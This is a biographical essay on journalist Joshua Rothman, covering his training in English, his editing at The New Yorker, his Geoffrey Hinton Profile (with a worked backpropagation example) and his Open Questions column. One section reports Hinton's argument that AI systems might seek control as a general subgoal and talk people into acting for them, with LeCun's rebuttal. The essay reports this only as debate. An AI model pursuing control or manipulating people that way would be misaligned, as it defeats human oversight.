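# Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker: His Career and How He Came to Write About AI

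## From a doctorate in English to editing at The New Yorker

Joshua Rothman is an American journalist and a staff writer at The New Yorker, where each instalment of his column, Open Questions, takes up one general question about human life. Readers interested in AI usually know him from his 2023 Profile of Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who helped to create the technology behind ChatGPT and then left Google to warn about it, or from his later essays on AI. In *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an April 2025 episode of the magazine's radio programme from WNYC Studios, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said that he often turns to Rothman with questions about AI and called him "absolutely fascinated by AI and deeply informed about it".

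Rothman came to writing about AI from literature, not computing. Most of the evidence for how he got there comes from him, in two long interviews. Chip Scanlan interviewed him by email for Nieman Storyboard, a site about the craft of narrative journalism, after the Hinton Profile came out in November 2023. *Joshua Rothman in conversation with Sophie Poole* (Poole, 2025) records a talk from December 2024, by which time he had stopped editing. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but this is only limited corroboration because both are his own.

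### College and graduate school

Rothman told Poole that he grew up in "a science household" with a mother who read a great deal. Throughout high school and college, he thought he might go into the sciences, but he majored in creative writing. He and his college roommates also ran an internet business, which he places in the era of Web 2.0. He must be using the phrase loosely. In his essay "Will A.I. Save the News?", he recalls that the attacks of September 11, 2001 happened in his senior year, so he would have graduated in about 2002, a couple of years before "Web 2.0" came into general use.

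The same essay opens with Rothman's admission that for many years he did not read the news. In college he read novels and magazines such as Wired and Spin, and he went online to look at record reviews. He had friends in economics who read The Economist, but he doubts he ever bought a newspaper at a newsstand. He subscribed to the Times and The Economist only after the attacks, and to The New Yorker later.

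He then studied for a doctorate in English at Harvard. He was probably teaching there by about 2005, because an October 2025 column, whose opening lines appear in RealClearBooks' *Joshua Rothman*, begins with a class he taught as a graduate student "around twenty years ago."

He wrote his dissertation in an English department, but he describes its subject as philosophy of mind, the branch of philosophy that asks how thoughts and feelings relate to the physical body. He told Poole that people are both brains and bodies, and that he wanted to see how brains and bodies express themselves in novels. The topic makes sense for a literary scholar, because novelists have to put a character's private thoughts and physical presence on the same page. As they write each sentence, they have to work out how the two relate, a question philosophers debate in general terms.

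Rothman once asked one of his dissertation advisers, who wrote biographies, why he wrote about thinkers' lives if their thoughts were what mattered. The adviser answered that biography was a useful discipline, because having to fit in the whole life and still explain the ideas puts pressure on a writer to get the ideas right. A New Yorker Profile, the magazine's long reported portrait of one person, attempts the same thing when its subject is a philosopher or a scientist, though a life story can just as easily leave too little room for the ideas.

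### What he took from Helen Vendler and Philip Fisher

Two of his professors are more prominent in Rothman's account of himself than his dissertation is. Helen Vendler, a poetry critic, made her students read a poem aloud with feeling and then explain why they had performed it that way. The explanation was the more important step, because students had to choose a tone for each line, such as bitter, coaxing or resigned, and could defend it only with some view of who was speaking and what had just happened to that person. They came to treat the poem as something a person said in a particular situation, rather than as an arrangement of words.

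Rothman concedes that many critics would disagree with this, and that the picture of a poet responding to a situation may not be true. The objection is serious, because the poet may have felt nothing of the kind and a poem need not be anybody's speech. He defends the exercise on practical grounds, saying that it connected poems to real life for him.

Philip Fisher did something similar with novels, which Rothman says he taught as though they took place in his students' world. Fisher left the plot where it was and described the human situation underneath it so vividly that readers recognised the situation as one of their own. An easier way is to move the plot to the present, as the film *Clueless* does with Jane Austen's *Emma*.

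Rothman's example is Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officers arrest a bank official one morning and a court then pursues him without ever telling him the charge. Readers tend to find the book baffling, and Rothman agrees that it looks abstract. But he thinks everyone knows the experience of suddenly realizing that they are morally confused and might be bad, guilty in ways they do not understand. They look for someone who can tell them how not to be guilty, but no person or book can. Rothman argues that anyone who has been in that position has been inside *The Trial* and will find it "completely transparent".

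This reading turns Kafka's court into something like a conscience, and a reader who thought the novel was about law or bureaucracy may feel that it leaves out the novel's subject. Still, it clearly shows what Rothman means when he says that Vendler and Fisher taught him that "ideas are everyday". He wants to show readers that ideas are already in their lives, which he contrasts with using ideas to lift people out of ordinary life into some higher realm. He told Poole that his whole writing career consists of doing what the two professors taught him to do.

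### 2008 and The Boston Globe

Rothman had wanted to be an English professor. He told Scanlan that he was wrapping up his dissertation in 2008 when the financial crisis brought academic hiring to a halt, and he told Poole that there were no jobs. He speaks of "finishing" the doctorate but doesn't say in either interview that he received the degree, so he shouldn't be called "Dr." without better evidence.

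He had other reasons for leaving besides the crash. An academic may spend five or ten years on a single project, and he had found that pace wrong for him. He felt academic life pulling him toward being "hyperspecialized", which he disliked; in college and graduate school he had loved learning in many directions at once. He also discovered that he needed an editor and a deadline. He told Scanlan that he had always wanted to be a writer, and that journalism looked like a practical way forward that would let him cover many subjects, including science and technology. It is unclear from his answers how much of this he knew in 2008 and how much he worked out later.

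His first real job in journalism was at The Boston Globe's Ideas section. He wrote two or three times a week for the paper's website, and the Globe then collected the posts for its Sunday edition. He says he wrote much faster and had much more fun with an editor to answer to. According to Scanlan, Rothman freelanced for a time between the Globe and The New Yorker.

He taught as well. Carnegie Council's *Joshua D. Rothman*, a short biography on the website of an American institute for ethics in international affairs, lists him as a former instructor in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, and as a former columnist for the Globe's Ideas section. It gives no dates for either post. (The middle initial invites a mistake: Joshua D. Rothman is also the name of a historian of American slavery, who is a different person.)

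By his own account, Rothman's early journalism did not follow the lesson of Vendler and Fisher. When he left the university, he first thought that his scholarly knowledge gave him the right to say things in print, and he wrote many pieces on that basis. He told Poole that he cringes to read them now. Better editors changed his mind, as did longer reported pieces about science, which taught him to value concision and lucidity. He began to ask how a piece could give every reader access to all of its ideas. So although he says his whole career has carried out his professors' teaching, he wrote as an expert for some years before returning to their approach.

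Rothman later moved from reading to reporting, a change he describes in his essay "An Academic's Journey Toward Reporting". Delight Springs' *On the soul of a materialist* (2025), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the essay at length. After he wrote a Profile of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher in the field of Rothman's dissertation, he found it hard to be satisfied with reading or thinking on his own. If someone's ideas puzzled or frustrated him, he now wanted to get to know the person.

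### Archive editor, ideas editor, staff writer

Rothman joined The New Yorker in 2012, according to Scanlan, who describes him as ideas editor of newyorker.com. He did not hold that title throughout, since his Carnegie Council biography calls him archive editor and a frequent writer for the website. The biography is undated, but it was presumably written around the fall of 2014, because it accompanies two podcasts from September and October of that year, part of a series on data and privacy. In one of them he was already bringing a novelist into an argument about technology, discussing Virginia Woolf alongside the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people ask search engines to drop links about them.

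An archive editor's duties at the magazine are hard to document. Rothman and a colleague, Eric Overbey, wrote the introduction to a selection of twelve classic New Yorker Profiles, which seems to have been part of that job.

By the time of the Hinton Profile in November 2023, he was ideas editor. It is unclear when he took the post, because the evidence leaves a nine-year gap between the two titles. Talking to Poole in December 2024, he spoke of the job in the past tense and said he had been writing his column weekly for "six months or something", which suggests that he changed jobs around the middle of that year. In April 2025 Remnick introduced him as a staff writer, a title for someone at The New Yorker whose main job is writing rather than editing. In a short biography, on a page that also gives the dates of a gathering in May 2026, the GoldLab Foundation describes him as a staff writer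 and former ideas editor.

### How the ideas editor's job worked

As ideas editor, Rothman handled pieces on science, technology, philosophy, literature and history, mostly for the website but often for the print magazine too. He told Poole that narrative journalism, the kind The New Yorker publishes, is a strange way to pass on knowledge. Someone who will never be a surgeon can read a long article about surgeons and still take away something that matters in their own life, which is what Rothman means by "the idea."

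Rothman says that little of the work was line editing, or correcting prose sentence by sentence. More of it was thinking closely with a writer about a single piece for a few months. He compares this to a small graduate seminar and says that it can be "a peak intellectual experience". He probably means the comparison seriously, since he had wanted to be a professor and found that there were no posts.

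Rothman was most interested in the part of the job that involved working with a writer over a long period. An editor notices a writer who is doing something interesting and works with her on one piece, then another, and over time the pieces become what he calls "essentially, a syllabus" that explores a subject. The magazine never announces such a plan, so readers see separate articles, perhaps many months apart, and can't know that an editor meant them to belong together.

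It is hard to say what Rothman contributed as an editor, because The New Yorker does not print an editor's name on an article, and he named none of the writers he had edited when he described the job to Scanlan and to Poole. He told Scanlan that he had covered AI for a few years "as an editor and writer". When he and his colleagues began to discuss a special issue on AI, he thought a Profile of Hinton would be a good way to get much of a sprawling subject into a single piece, and he wrote it himself. He may have had considerable influence on the magazine's other AI coverage, but there is no public list of the pieces he edited.

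He also found the job very stressful. He told Poole that a writer's worst problem is being late, and that the editor shields the writer from the machinery of the publication. Nobody shields the editor, who is "a cog in the machine". His inbox was always overflowing, and he felt that he was always the one holding other people up.

Rothman also has an editor of his own. For many years it has been Henry Finder, the magazine's editorial director, and Rothman compares working with him to a writing seminar that continues from one piece to the next. Finder presses him on both the craft and the thinking, and reminds him what the ideal version of a piece would be. When Scanlan admired a description of Hinton's life as "grief-shadowed", Rothman replied that his editor had suggested the phrase in place of "something windier".

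While he held the editing job, his own writing had to fit around it, and he managed only a few pieces a year.

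## The Geoffrey Hinton profile and the work that led to it

Rothman had been talking and writing about computers and minds for nearly a decade before he met Geoffrey Hinton, though he began with data rather than AI. His two podcasts from the autumn of 2014 were about "big data", the mass collection and analysis of the traces people leave, mostly online.

### Data, minds and faked pictures

In Carnegie Council's *Big Data, Virginia Woolf, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2014), Rothman retells part of Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. A friend, Sally, kisses the teenage Clarissa on a terrace, and Clarissa never tells anyone. Of the two men interested in her, Clarissa marries Richard, who leaves her alone, rather than Peter, who constantly asks why she thinks and feels what she does. Rothman argues that people can ruin some experiences by examining them too closely. He also criticizes both the data companies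 and their critics. YouTube's guesses about its users are often badly wrong, he says, yet frightening stories about lost privacy encourage people to believe that knowing enough facts about someone amounts to knowing them. He thinks people are "unknowable", and that trusting the data is about as dangerous as sharing it.

Eight weeks later Rothman sounded less sure. In Carnegie Council's *The Bright Side to Big Data* (2014), he describes a badge from Alex Pentland's laboratory at MIT, about the size of a deck of cards, which records where its wearer is, whom they are facing and how their tone of voice changes, but not what they say. Pentland tried it at a Bank of America call centre, where he persuaded the managers to rearrange the coffee breaks so that employees could chat. The more they chatted, the faster they dealt with calls. Rothman found the badge "quite scary" because it gave the employer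 "a very true version" of a person. The two views are compatible, since what people post online is different from what their bodies do. But he goes too far when he says that Pentland is measuring "actual emotions", because someone still has to infer the emotion from the pitch and posture that the badge picks up.

Rothman's Profile of Daniel Dennett, printed in The New Yorker as *A Science of the Soul* (2017), brought him closer to AI. Dennett held that the mind is wholly physical and that consciousness comes in degrees. He described the brain as layers of subsystems that "sort of" know, decide and feel, and that together add up to the real thing, with no single moment at which consciousness begins. His main opponent, David Chalmers, thinks that even a complete description of what the brain does would not explain why there is an inner life at all. Rothman had sided with Chalmers for years,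 but near the end of the Profile he writes that a serious illness in his family moved him to Dennett's side. The change matters for his later work because someone who accepts "sort of" minds can ask whether a computer program sort of understands, a question that hardly makes sense if consciousness is all or nothing.

Dennett also gave Rothman a technique. Dennett thought that arguments rarely change what people find natural and that stories do it better, so he invented what he called "intuition pumps". In one, scientists keep a philosopher's brain in a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to his body, which they send to Tulsa. When the radio fails, he is suddenly in Houston. Only neurons and machines have changed, but it is now hard to say where he was before. Rothman told Scanlan that he is always trying to emulate Dennett in this, and that the Dennett Profile was "tremendously useful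 preparation" for writing about Hinton. The technique's obvious weakness is that a good story can just as easily make a wrong idea feel natural.

In November 2018 Rothman wrote about faked images. ArtsJournal's copy of the article, *In the Age of A.I., Is Seeing Still Believing?* (2018), has no byline, but KCRW's *How A.I. is making it tough to distinguish real from fake videos* names him as the New Yorker writer who visited the Berkeley laboratory where much of the article is set. The article opens with an unsolved killing. A surveillance camera had recorded the killers' car, but the licence plate was a blur of about ten pixels. Hany Farid, an expert on doctored photographs, had his team generate tens of millions of artificial plates, blur them with a simulated version of the camera, and train a neural network to match blurs to characters. The network identified the last three characters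 with some confidence, which was enough to pick one car from the detectives' list.

The same article contains the beginning of an argument that Hinton would make to Rothman five years later. Alexei Efros, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, asked his students to guess the next word after "we need", and they recognised the exercise as autocomplete. He then showed them that they could do the same with the frames of a video. He told Rothman that "prediction is really the hallmark of intelligence". Rothman doesn't seem to have taken the remark as far as Hinton does. He said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview from November 2023, that he had thought AI was "just statistics" until he wrote the Hinton Profile.

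Rothman profiled the science-fiction novelist William Gibson a year after the piece on images. An excerpt in The Loop's *How William Gibson keeps his science fiction real* (2019) describes how Gibson set his novels closer and closer to the present, until the ones he published in 2003, 2007 and 2010 took place in the year before they came out. Rothman told Scanlan that he returns to Gibson whenever he writes about technology, to remind himself that new machines have old roots: "You always have to rewind further than you think." In the Hinton Profile he goes back to 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, and then to the nineteenth century and George Boole, Hinton's great-great-grandfather, whose two-valued logic underlies computing.

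### Four nights on an island

Rothman had about 10,000 words for *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), his Profile of Geoffrey Hinton. He told Poole that it took him "months and months". The Profile appeared in a special issue on AI, according to The New Yorker, with companion pieces on subjects such as police use of facial recognition.

To prepare, Rothman read histories of AI and an oral history of neural networks, and bought a textbook called *Deep Learning*, endorsed by both Hinton and Elon Musk. He couldn't follow the notation, so he took a Khan Academy course in linear algebra, which helped on the island, where Hinton sometimes explained himself in equations. Rothman was still nervous. He said on the radio that Hinton began their first conversation by quizzing him on the philosophy of mind.

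After that one video call, he saved everything else for Hinton's cottage on Georgian Bay, in Ontario, where he stayed four nights. He chose the cottage over Toronto because he thought it was almost a stand-in for Hinton's personality, and he compared it to the Ramsays' house in Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. He carried a voice recorder and a camera, and wrote up scenes at the end of each day. He put off talking to Hinton's colleagues until after the visit because he wanted to meet Hinton as a person before he heard about him as a technologist. He then spoke to "maybe a dozen people on background" but quoted only a few, to keep the piece focused on Hinton. As a result, the Profile has little room for anyone who disagrees with him.

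Rothman's editor, Henry Finder, had also edited his previous Profile, of the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, and Rothman wanted to apply what he had learned from Finder on that piece. He told Scanlan that he also used AI "a lot", though not really for the writing or reporting. He regularly talked with ChatGPT, often by voice, about itself, Hinton and the ethics of AI, and he liked it best when he told it to be snarky. When asked whether writer's block was real, it suggested that he might not be cut out for the work. He also tried out metaphors for technical ideas on it and asked it for variations. Because the Hinton Profile depends so much on metaphor, this was closer to using AI for the writing than his description implies, although he doesn't say that any of ChatGPT's suggestions were published.

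### How a neural network learns

The Profile alternates between Hinton's life and his science, often within a page. Rothman wanted the two to move forward together, and he uses objects on the island to move between them. For instance, Hinton had stuck notes for his contractor to the unfinished parts of the house, and Rothman goes from these notes to the question of what it would mean for an artificial mind to label things.

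A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the strength, or "weight", of the connection it came through, adds the results, and sends on a number that depends on the total. Hinton explained on the radio that neurons get inputs and, if they get enough, "they go ping". The units are arranged in layers. Data such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph enters at the bottom, and an answer comes out at the top. All the information the network has learned is stored in its weights, and nobody writes a rule for telling a handwritten 7 from a 1. The hard part is finding good weights.

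A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During training, a program goes through an enormous amount of writing, compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's weights to make that word a little more probable. To write, the model chooses a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

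Backpropagation is the method for working out which weights to adjust, and by how much. Several researchers had explored it since the 1960s, and in 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how it could train a network with many layers. Rothman compares the network to a court, with the top layer as a jury that tries an endless series of cases. When a judge tells the jurors that their verdict was wrong, they discover that three of them did most to mislead the others. Those three blame the parents, teachers and favourite pundits who misinformed them, who blame their own influences in turn. Once the blame has travelled back, everyone goes into the next case listening a little less to the people who misled them and a little more to those who didn't.

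A very small network shows what the computer does. Suppose that an input of 1 travels along a connection of weight 0.5 to a middle unit, which sends the resulting 0.5 along a connection of weight 2 to the output. The output is 1. If the right answer was 0, the output is too high by 1, and the calculation works backward from there:

- The second connection was carrying 0.5, so a small increase in its weight would raise the output by half as much. Its share of the blame is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
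- A small increase in the first weight would reach the output only after the second connection had doubled it. Its share is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

The program now moves each weight against its share of the blame, by a tenth of that share, say. The weights become 1.95 and 0.3, and the output falls from 1 to 0.585, which is closer to 0. In a full network each unit feeds many others, so its blame is a sum over all of them:

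δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

Here δₖ is the blame already calculated for unit k in the layer above, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit k, and f′(zⱼ) is how sharply unit j responds to a small change in its total input. The blame for a connection is the δ of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit.

Rothman's court analogy gets much of this right. Blame does move backward one layer at a time, and the remedy is to change the weight each unit gives to each of its sources, in proportion. But his judge tells the jurors only that they were wrong. Training a network also requires the size of the error, as Rothman writes later in the piece, and its direction. A verdict of guilty or not guilty would be useless because the method measures the effects of slight changes, and a slight change in one juror's opinion usually leaves the verdict the same. His jurors also examine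 their own consciences, but in a network the training program does the arithmetic for all the units.

More importantly, the metaphor leaves out the case itself, so someone who knew only the metaphor would have trouble saying where the evidence comes in. Parents and teachers shape a juror over many years, but the lower layers of a network respond to each new input, and the blame depends on what each unit did with that input. If the middle unit in the example had been sending 0, its connection to the output would have received no blame.

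Rothman told Scanlan that he had also tried comparing backpropagation to a presidential election in which the wrong candidate wins, and to a company whose staff carry out the chief executive's orders badly. He preferred the court, which he calls Kafkaesque, because it captures something authoritarian about the process, in which humans ultimately tell the machine what is right. This fairly describes a network learning from photographs that people have labelled. It suits a large language model less well, since for most of its training the right answer is the next word in the text, and no person decides it. Kafka is also an odd choice because the accused in his court never learns the charge, while backpropagation calculates exactly how much each connection contributed to the error.

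The metaphor also conveys Hinton's distaste for backpropagation, which he told Rothman was "so unsatisfying intellectually". He had loved an earlier design, the Boltzmann machine, which he created with Terrence Sejnowski. Rothman explains it using the example of a police kit for assembling faces from parts. The network learns without a judge, adjusting its features to fit real faces better while it is "awake" and to fit a face it has made up worse while it is "asleep". But randomness tended to overwhelm large Boltzmann machines, and backpropagation worked better.

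Rothman leaves one more image mostly unexplained. Hinton cuts down a cedar, making his notches carefully and then letting gravity bring it down. Rothman later compares this to the way researchers set up a network and then have to let the training run. He told Scanlan that he also had in mind gradient descent, the procedure that uses the results of backpropagation. It is usually pictured as a landscape in which height stands for error and training means repeatedly stepping downhill. Rothman had no room to explain this, which is a pity because the jury comparison leaves out the slope.

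### What Hinton argues

Hinton's first claim is that large language models understand text. He told Rothman that people dismiss them as "glorified autocomplete" without thinking about what very good autocomplete would take. To predict the next word really well, he argued, a system has to understand what the text means, so training it to predict forces it to understand. Part of his evidence was that ChatGPT could explain a joke he had written to someone at Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron". It explained the contradiction in terms and, once he pointed out the space, the allusion to the drug OxyContin.

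The argument is weakest at the word "forces". A system might predict well through a mixture of shortcuts that nobody would call understanding, and one good explanation of a joke can't rule that out. The sceptics in Rothman's profile raise a different objection, that people learn by living in the world while a model only processes writing about it. Hinton answers with a dead dragonfly from his cupboard. The larva turned to soup and the soup became a dragonfly, he says, and in the same way text went into the model and something else came out. The comparison is an intuition pump in Dennett's sense. It makes the claim easier to imagine, but it gives someone who doubts that the model understands no new reason to change their mind.

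On the radio, Rothman challenged Hinton by saying that writing feels like something he does deliberately, from the top down. Hinton asked how the next word comes to him in the middle of a sentence. He said Rothman had no idea, because the choice draws on more or less everything he has ever learned, and told him, "You're just an auto-complete device." Remnick, who was hosting, objected on his writer's behalf, but Rothman wasn't offended. He told Scanlan that an unconscious process of this kind may well make up most of mental life.

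The second claim explains why Hinton became frightened so late. People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired alike. Copies of a neural network have identical wiring, and their weights are just numbers, so ten thousand copies can each train on different data and share the changes to their weights. By comparison, Rothman said, when he learns something he has to write a 10,000-word article, and Remnick has to stay awake through it. In his last years at Google, Hinton worked on chips that would build the weights into the hardware, as a brain does. He thought they might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt, but each chip would have to learn for itself, and its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. He came to think, with regret, that networks that can be copied might be more powerful.

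Hinton also worries that AI systems could seek control. An effective system has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as a traveller who wants to get home sets out for the airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, and the most general is to get more control. Hinton doesn't think this takes an ego, since a chess program tries to win without an inner voice that wants to. Keeping such a system away from levers and buttons wouldn't help, because it could talk people into using them. He says that nobody knows how to prevent this danger, which he treats as separate from that of a dictator ordering a machine to kill.

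The reasoning shows that control would be useful to a capable system with an open-ended goal. To conclude that such a system would take over, one must also assume that it plans far enough ahead to notice this and that its training hasn't given it a stronger reason to hold back. Hinton's disagreement with Yann LeCun, a former collaborator who was then running AI research at Meta, is largely about the second assumption.

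### LeCun, the spiders and the "humanist piece"

LeCun told Rothman that he wasn't scared. He thought that it would be "relatively easy" to give AI systems objectives that match human ones, and that the wish to dominate comes from testosterone, not intelligence. Rothman replies in the Profile that the spiders at Hinton's cottage had no wish to dominate either, but their webs covered the windows. Ant colonies don't "want" anything, but they still ford rivers and kill their competitors in vast numbers.

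This is a good answer to half of what LeCun said. If spiders without ambition can take over a window, an AI's lack of testosterone is no protection. But the spiders have no bearing on whether engineers can choose safe objectives. Natural selection gave spiders their habits by favouring the ones that spread, and LeCun could say that he and his colleagues would select for something else.

Rothman then declines to take a side, writing that "either Hinton or LeCun could be right." The piece isn't quite as neutral as that. He told Scanlan that the webs on the windows had become a metaphor for how AI might grow to cover the world, and that he tried them in several places before putting them, faintly lit by the sun, in an earlier scene. Readers therefore see an image that counters LeCun's view before they read what he says. Rothman also spent four nights with Hinton, while LeCun gets a few quotations.

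The refusal follows from how Rothman thinks about Profiles. He told Poole that the implicit question in them is what type of person a set of ideas would suit, not "Is this person right?" That approach is sensible for a philosopher or a painter but less satisfactory for Hinton, because whether AI systems will try to take control is a question of fact that his temperament can't settle. Rothman was more willing to give his own view on the radio. He said Hinton's view "freaked me out", but that people are smart, and if they can build the technology they can "hopefully control it in some way", and he thought it was worth it.

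Rothman told Scanlan that he wanted to write "a humanist piece" that anybody could read, showing how curiosity about our own minds had led to AI. He also wanted to counter the idea, found in films such as *Ex Machina*, that the scientists behind it must be cold. Hinton's second and third wives both died of cancer, and he raised the subject in his first conversation with Rothman. In the Profile, Hinton says he should "probably" tell Rothman about them, but a year later Rothman told Poole that Hinton had made this a condition for taking part. Hinton also saw a connection to AI. He said that people react to AI as they first react to cancer, by asking how to cut it out, when they should be asking how to make it less awful. When Rothman asked why we don't "just unplug it", Hinton granted that the world might be better off without AI but said that competition between nations would keep it going.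 He said he didn't know what to do instead.

Rothman gives these fears a lot of space, but he regarded them as only one of the reasons for the piece. He told Scanlan that the real news was the large language model, and that the central question was whether artificial intelligence is "a kind of real intelligence". He returns to that question as he leaves the cottage, where the sun is on a canoe that Hinton's third wife had restored and a few chairs face the water. He writes that an AI might be able to imagine a place like this, but asks whether it would ever need one.

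## How the Open Questions column works

When Rothman spoke to Poole in December 2024, he had not written a Profile since the one of Hinton and was instead writing roughly 2,000 words a week for Open Questions. *The Intersect with Cory Corrine*, a podcast he appeared on in 2025, says in its biography of him that the column explores "what it means to be human". The GoldLab Foundation says it is about "intellectual life". Either description would cover nearly anything, so the column's titles are more helpful. They include "What Can We Learn From Broken Things?", "Why Are We Tormented By the Future?" and "Should You Just Give Up?", which are questions people ask themselves without having read any philosophy.

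Some magazines publish ideas to provoke or to win an argument, but Rothman told Poole that he is on "the more genteel side" of the field. He wants the column to be a refuge from the news, and he admits it contains some nostalgia for college.

### When it began

The weekly column probably began around June 2024, based on a rough estimate Rothman gave Poole. One column is dated August 6, so he had started by then. His estimate was for the weekly schedule, so he may have written a few columns less often before that.

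Lists of the columns sometimes include older work. Poole counts "Are You the Same Person You Used to Be?" among them, but it was a magazine essay from 2022, when Rothman was still an editor. The New Yorker often gives an article different headlines in print and online, and the print headline for this one was "Becoming You." Natasha Unsworth cites it under that title in *Who Do You Think You Are?*, with the date October 10, 2022. People probably take it for a column because its online headline is the same kind of question. Rothman had evidently worked out much of the approach before the weekly column began.

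### From a suitcase to a general question

Rothman says that some of his questions come "from below", when he notices an ordinary part of life and senses that it could lead to something more interesting. Others come from the top, already in philosophical form, and he then has to connect them to something practical. "Should You Just Give Up?" is of the second kind, since many thinkers have asked when an effort becomes futile and whether futile efforts have any point.

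Rothman's example of a question from below is "Why Can't You Pack a Bag?", which he drew from his own life and had just written when he met Poole. He told her that packing leads naturally to questions about predicting the future and knowing your own limits, including what you can endure and what you will enjoy.

Packing even a single item can raise those questions. Suppose a woman is packing for four days at the coast and can't decide whether to take her running shoes. She can look up the weather, but she also has to predict whether she will want to run, and at home in the evening it is easy to have good intentions. To decide on a second sweater, she has to judge how much cold she can put up with. She can't pack for every possibility, because the bag wouldn't close. Packing is hard partly because she doesn't know what she will be like on the trip, and people have the same trouble when they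 accept a job or move to another city.

Rothman requires that the step from the small thing to the large one not be "false or forced". Packing meets this condition fairly well, because it is hard to explain why packing is difficult without mentioning prediction. But people who can't pack because they are tired or own too many clothes would learn little about themselves from the philosophy.

Rothman described a second column, "Why Can't You Just Deal with It?", to Poole in the week he was writing it. He had already distinguished its subject from procrastination, which he defined as putting off an item on a to-do list. He was writing about bigger problems, such as having to sell your late father's house to pay for your daughter's college tuition. He thought the subject raised questions about human will, but he was more interested in how people talk to themselves when they are stuck, and how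 they might talk themselves out of it.

Russ Smith's *It's No Big Deal* (Splice Today, 2025) quotes from the finished column. Rothman still draws the contrast with procrastination, but more sharply, saying that people who aren't dealing with something are trying and that the trouble is "defeat". His example in the quoted passage is a home office that has to become a nursery. If that is where you work on your novel or your songs, he writes, emptying it might make you afraid as well as wistful. This example suits his purpose better than a house sale, which is hard for many practical reasons, because clearing a room is easy enough that someone who can't do it has to look for another explanation.

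Rothman opens many of the columns with something from his own life. RealClearBooks gives the first lines of seven pieces from 2025, some of them probably magazine essays and not columns. Five of the seven begin this way. In one, his six-year-old son is building cities out of foam blocks in the bath, and in another, his in-laws own a beach bungalow in a development that has hardly changed in fifty years. He told Poole that his children come up so often because his life is "very concentrated". He lives in a small town and walks to the same places every day, and it isn't uncommon for him to see his own footprints from the day before.

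After the opening he may bring in a poet, a scientist, a philosopher or something from popular culture. He likes mixing them, and he also wants to draw on what he and his readers already have in common. The wider the range, the more likely a given reader is to recognise something.

### An idea that readers can take away

Rothman wants a column to read like an interesting overheard conversation, but to reach a definite point. It should end with a "portable" idea, which he defines as one the reader could take away and explain clearly to someone else.

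Rothman doesn't think the idea behind a column has to be profound. Ideally, readers have already wondered about the question but got nowhere, because they lacked the time or had never come across the right considerations in the right order. While reading the column, they can make some progress. This aim is modest for an essay on a philosophical question, but sensible given the 2,000-word length.

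The 2022 essay gives some evidence of how well his ideas travel. Matthew Dicks, in *Divider or continuer?*, explains its central distinction on his own website. He asks readers to think of an early version of themselves. If that person still feels like them, they are probably "Continuers", and if that person feels like somebody else, they are probably "Dividers". Anyone could repeat this at dinner, so the idea passes Rothman's test. (His name travelled less well: Dicks calls him Jonathan.)

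Dicks also writes that a Divider "seeks to change" with age. His test doesn't show that, since a person can feel cut off from childhood without having wanted to be. He credits Rothman with proposing the idea first, but the philosopher Galen Strawson had drawn a similar distinction in 2004 between people who experience themselves as lasting through time and people who don't. Ideas that are easy to repeat tend to lose their history and qualifications as people pass them on.

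### Giving up the expert's position

The column depends on Rothman having changed his mind about how a writer earns the right to be read. He told Poole that when someone writes as an expert, "the writer always knows more than the reader." His early journalism was like that, but by the time of the column he wanted to "leave nobody behind".

Simpler sentences were only part of the solution. Rothman illustrated the other part with an example from Karl Ove Knausgaard's latest series of novels, which he was reading and in which a character talks about reading Nietzsche. Nietzsche's "eternal return" is the thought that you will live your life again, exactly as it was, an endless number of times. Rothman says this sounds crazy or boring if you merely explain it, and becomes powerful only for someone with certain feelings, in certain circumstances, so a writer who wants to explain it has to create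 the situation first. Nietzsche seems to have thought so too, since in *The Gay Science* a demon tells a person about it in their loneliest hour.

Rothman adds that this works because ideas "come out of situations". That may be true, but it doesn't show that an idea is right. Someone can arrive at a false belief through grief or fear, and a writer who recreates that feeling well will make the belief easier for readers to share. The method is riskier when the idea is a claim about the world that could be wrong than when it is mainly a way of seeing one's own life.

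He says the first essay of this type that he thought was "actually good" was about making big decisions. He doesn't name it, and there are two candidates. One is "The Impossible Decision," which the University of St Andrews lists as an article of about 2,500 words, published in the Page-Turner section of The New Yorker's website on April 23, 2013. It was about the work of L. A. Paul, a philosopher who studies experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way.

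Paul's problem is worth setting out, because packing a bag is a mild case of it. A standard rule for making decisions is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

For each option a, you multiply the value V of every possible outcome o by its probability if you choose a, and add up the results. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a first child can't fill in V. They can read surveys of parents, but they can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and the child may change what they care about. The woman with the running shoes has an easier decision because she has been on holiday before and has some idea of the values. She is mainly unsure of the probabilities, and she can buy a sweater if she gets them wrong.

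The other candidate is a 2019 essay by Rothman, listed in FindCenter's *The Art of Decision-Making*, with a subtitle about choosing what sort of person to become, and not only what to do. It is more likely to be the one he meant, because he told Poole that the good essay came after he had been writing such pieces for a long time, and in April 2013 he had been at the magazine for only about a year.

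### A week instead of months

Rothman had months for the Hinton Profile, and he says that with a Profile "you make it as perfect as you can." He calls the column "much more of a performance", and when he sits down to write he doesn't know whether the conversation will turn into a finished idea. He sometimes rereads old columns and sees what he should have done differently, but he can use the lesson almost immediately in the next column.

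A full year at this rate would come to about 100,000 words, the equivalent of roughly twelve Profiles at the 8,000 words he mentioned to Poole. He could hardly report every column as he would a Profile. When Longreads recommended his essay on AI and reading, it observed that "informed speculation leads the way", with a few data points for texture. That is a fair description of what a writer can do in a week, and the approach suits a question about packing better than one about what an industry will do next.

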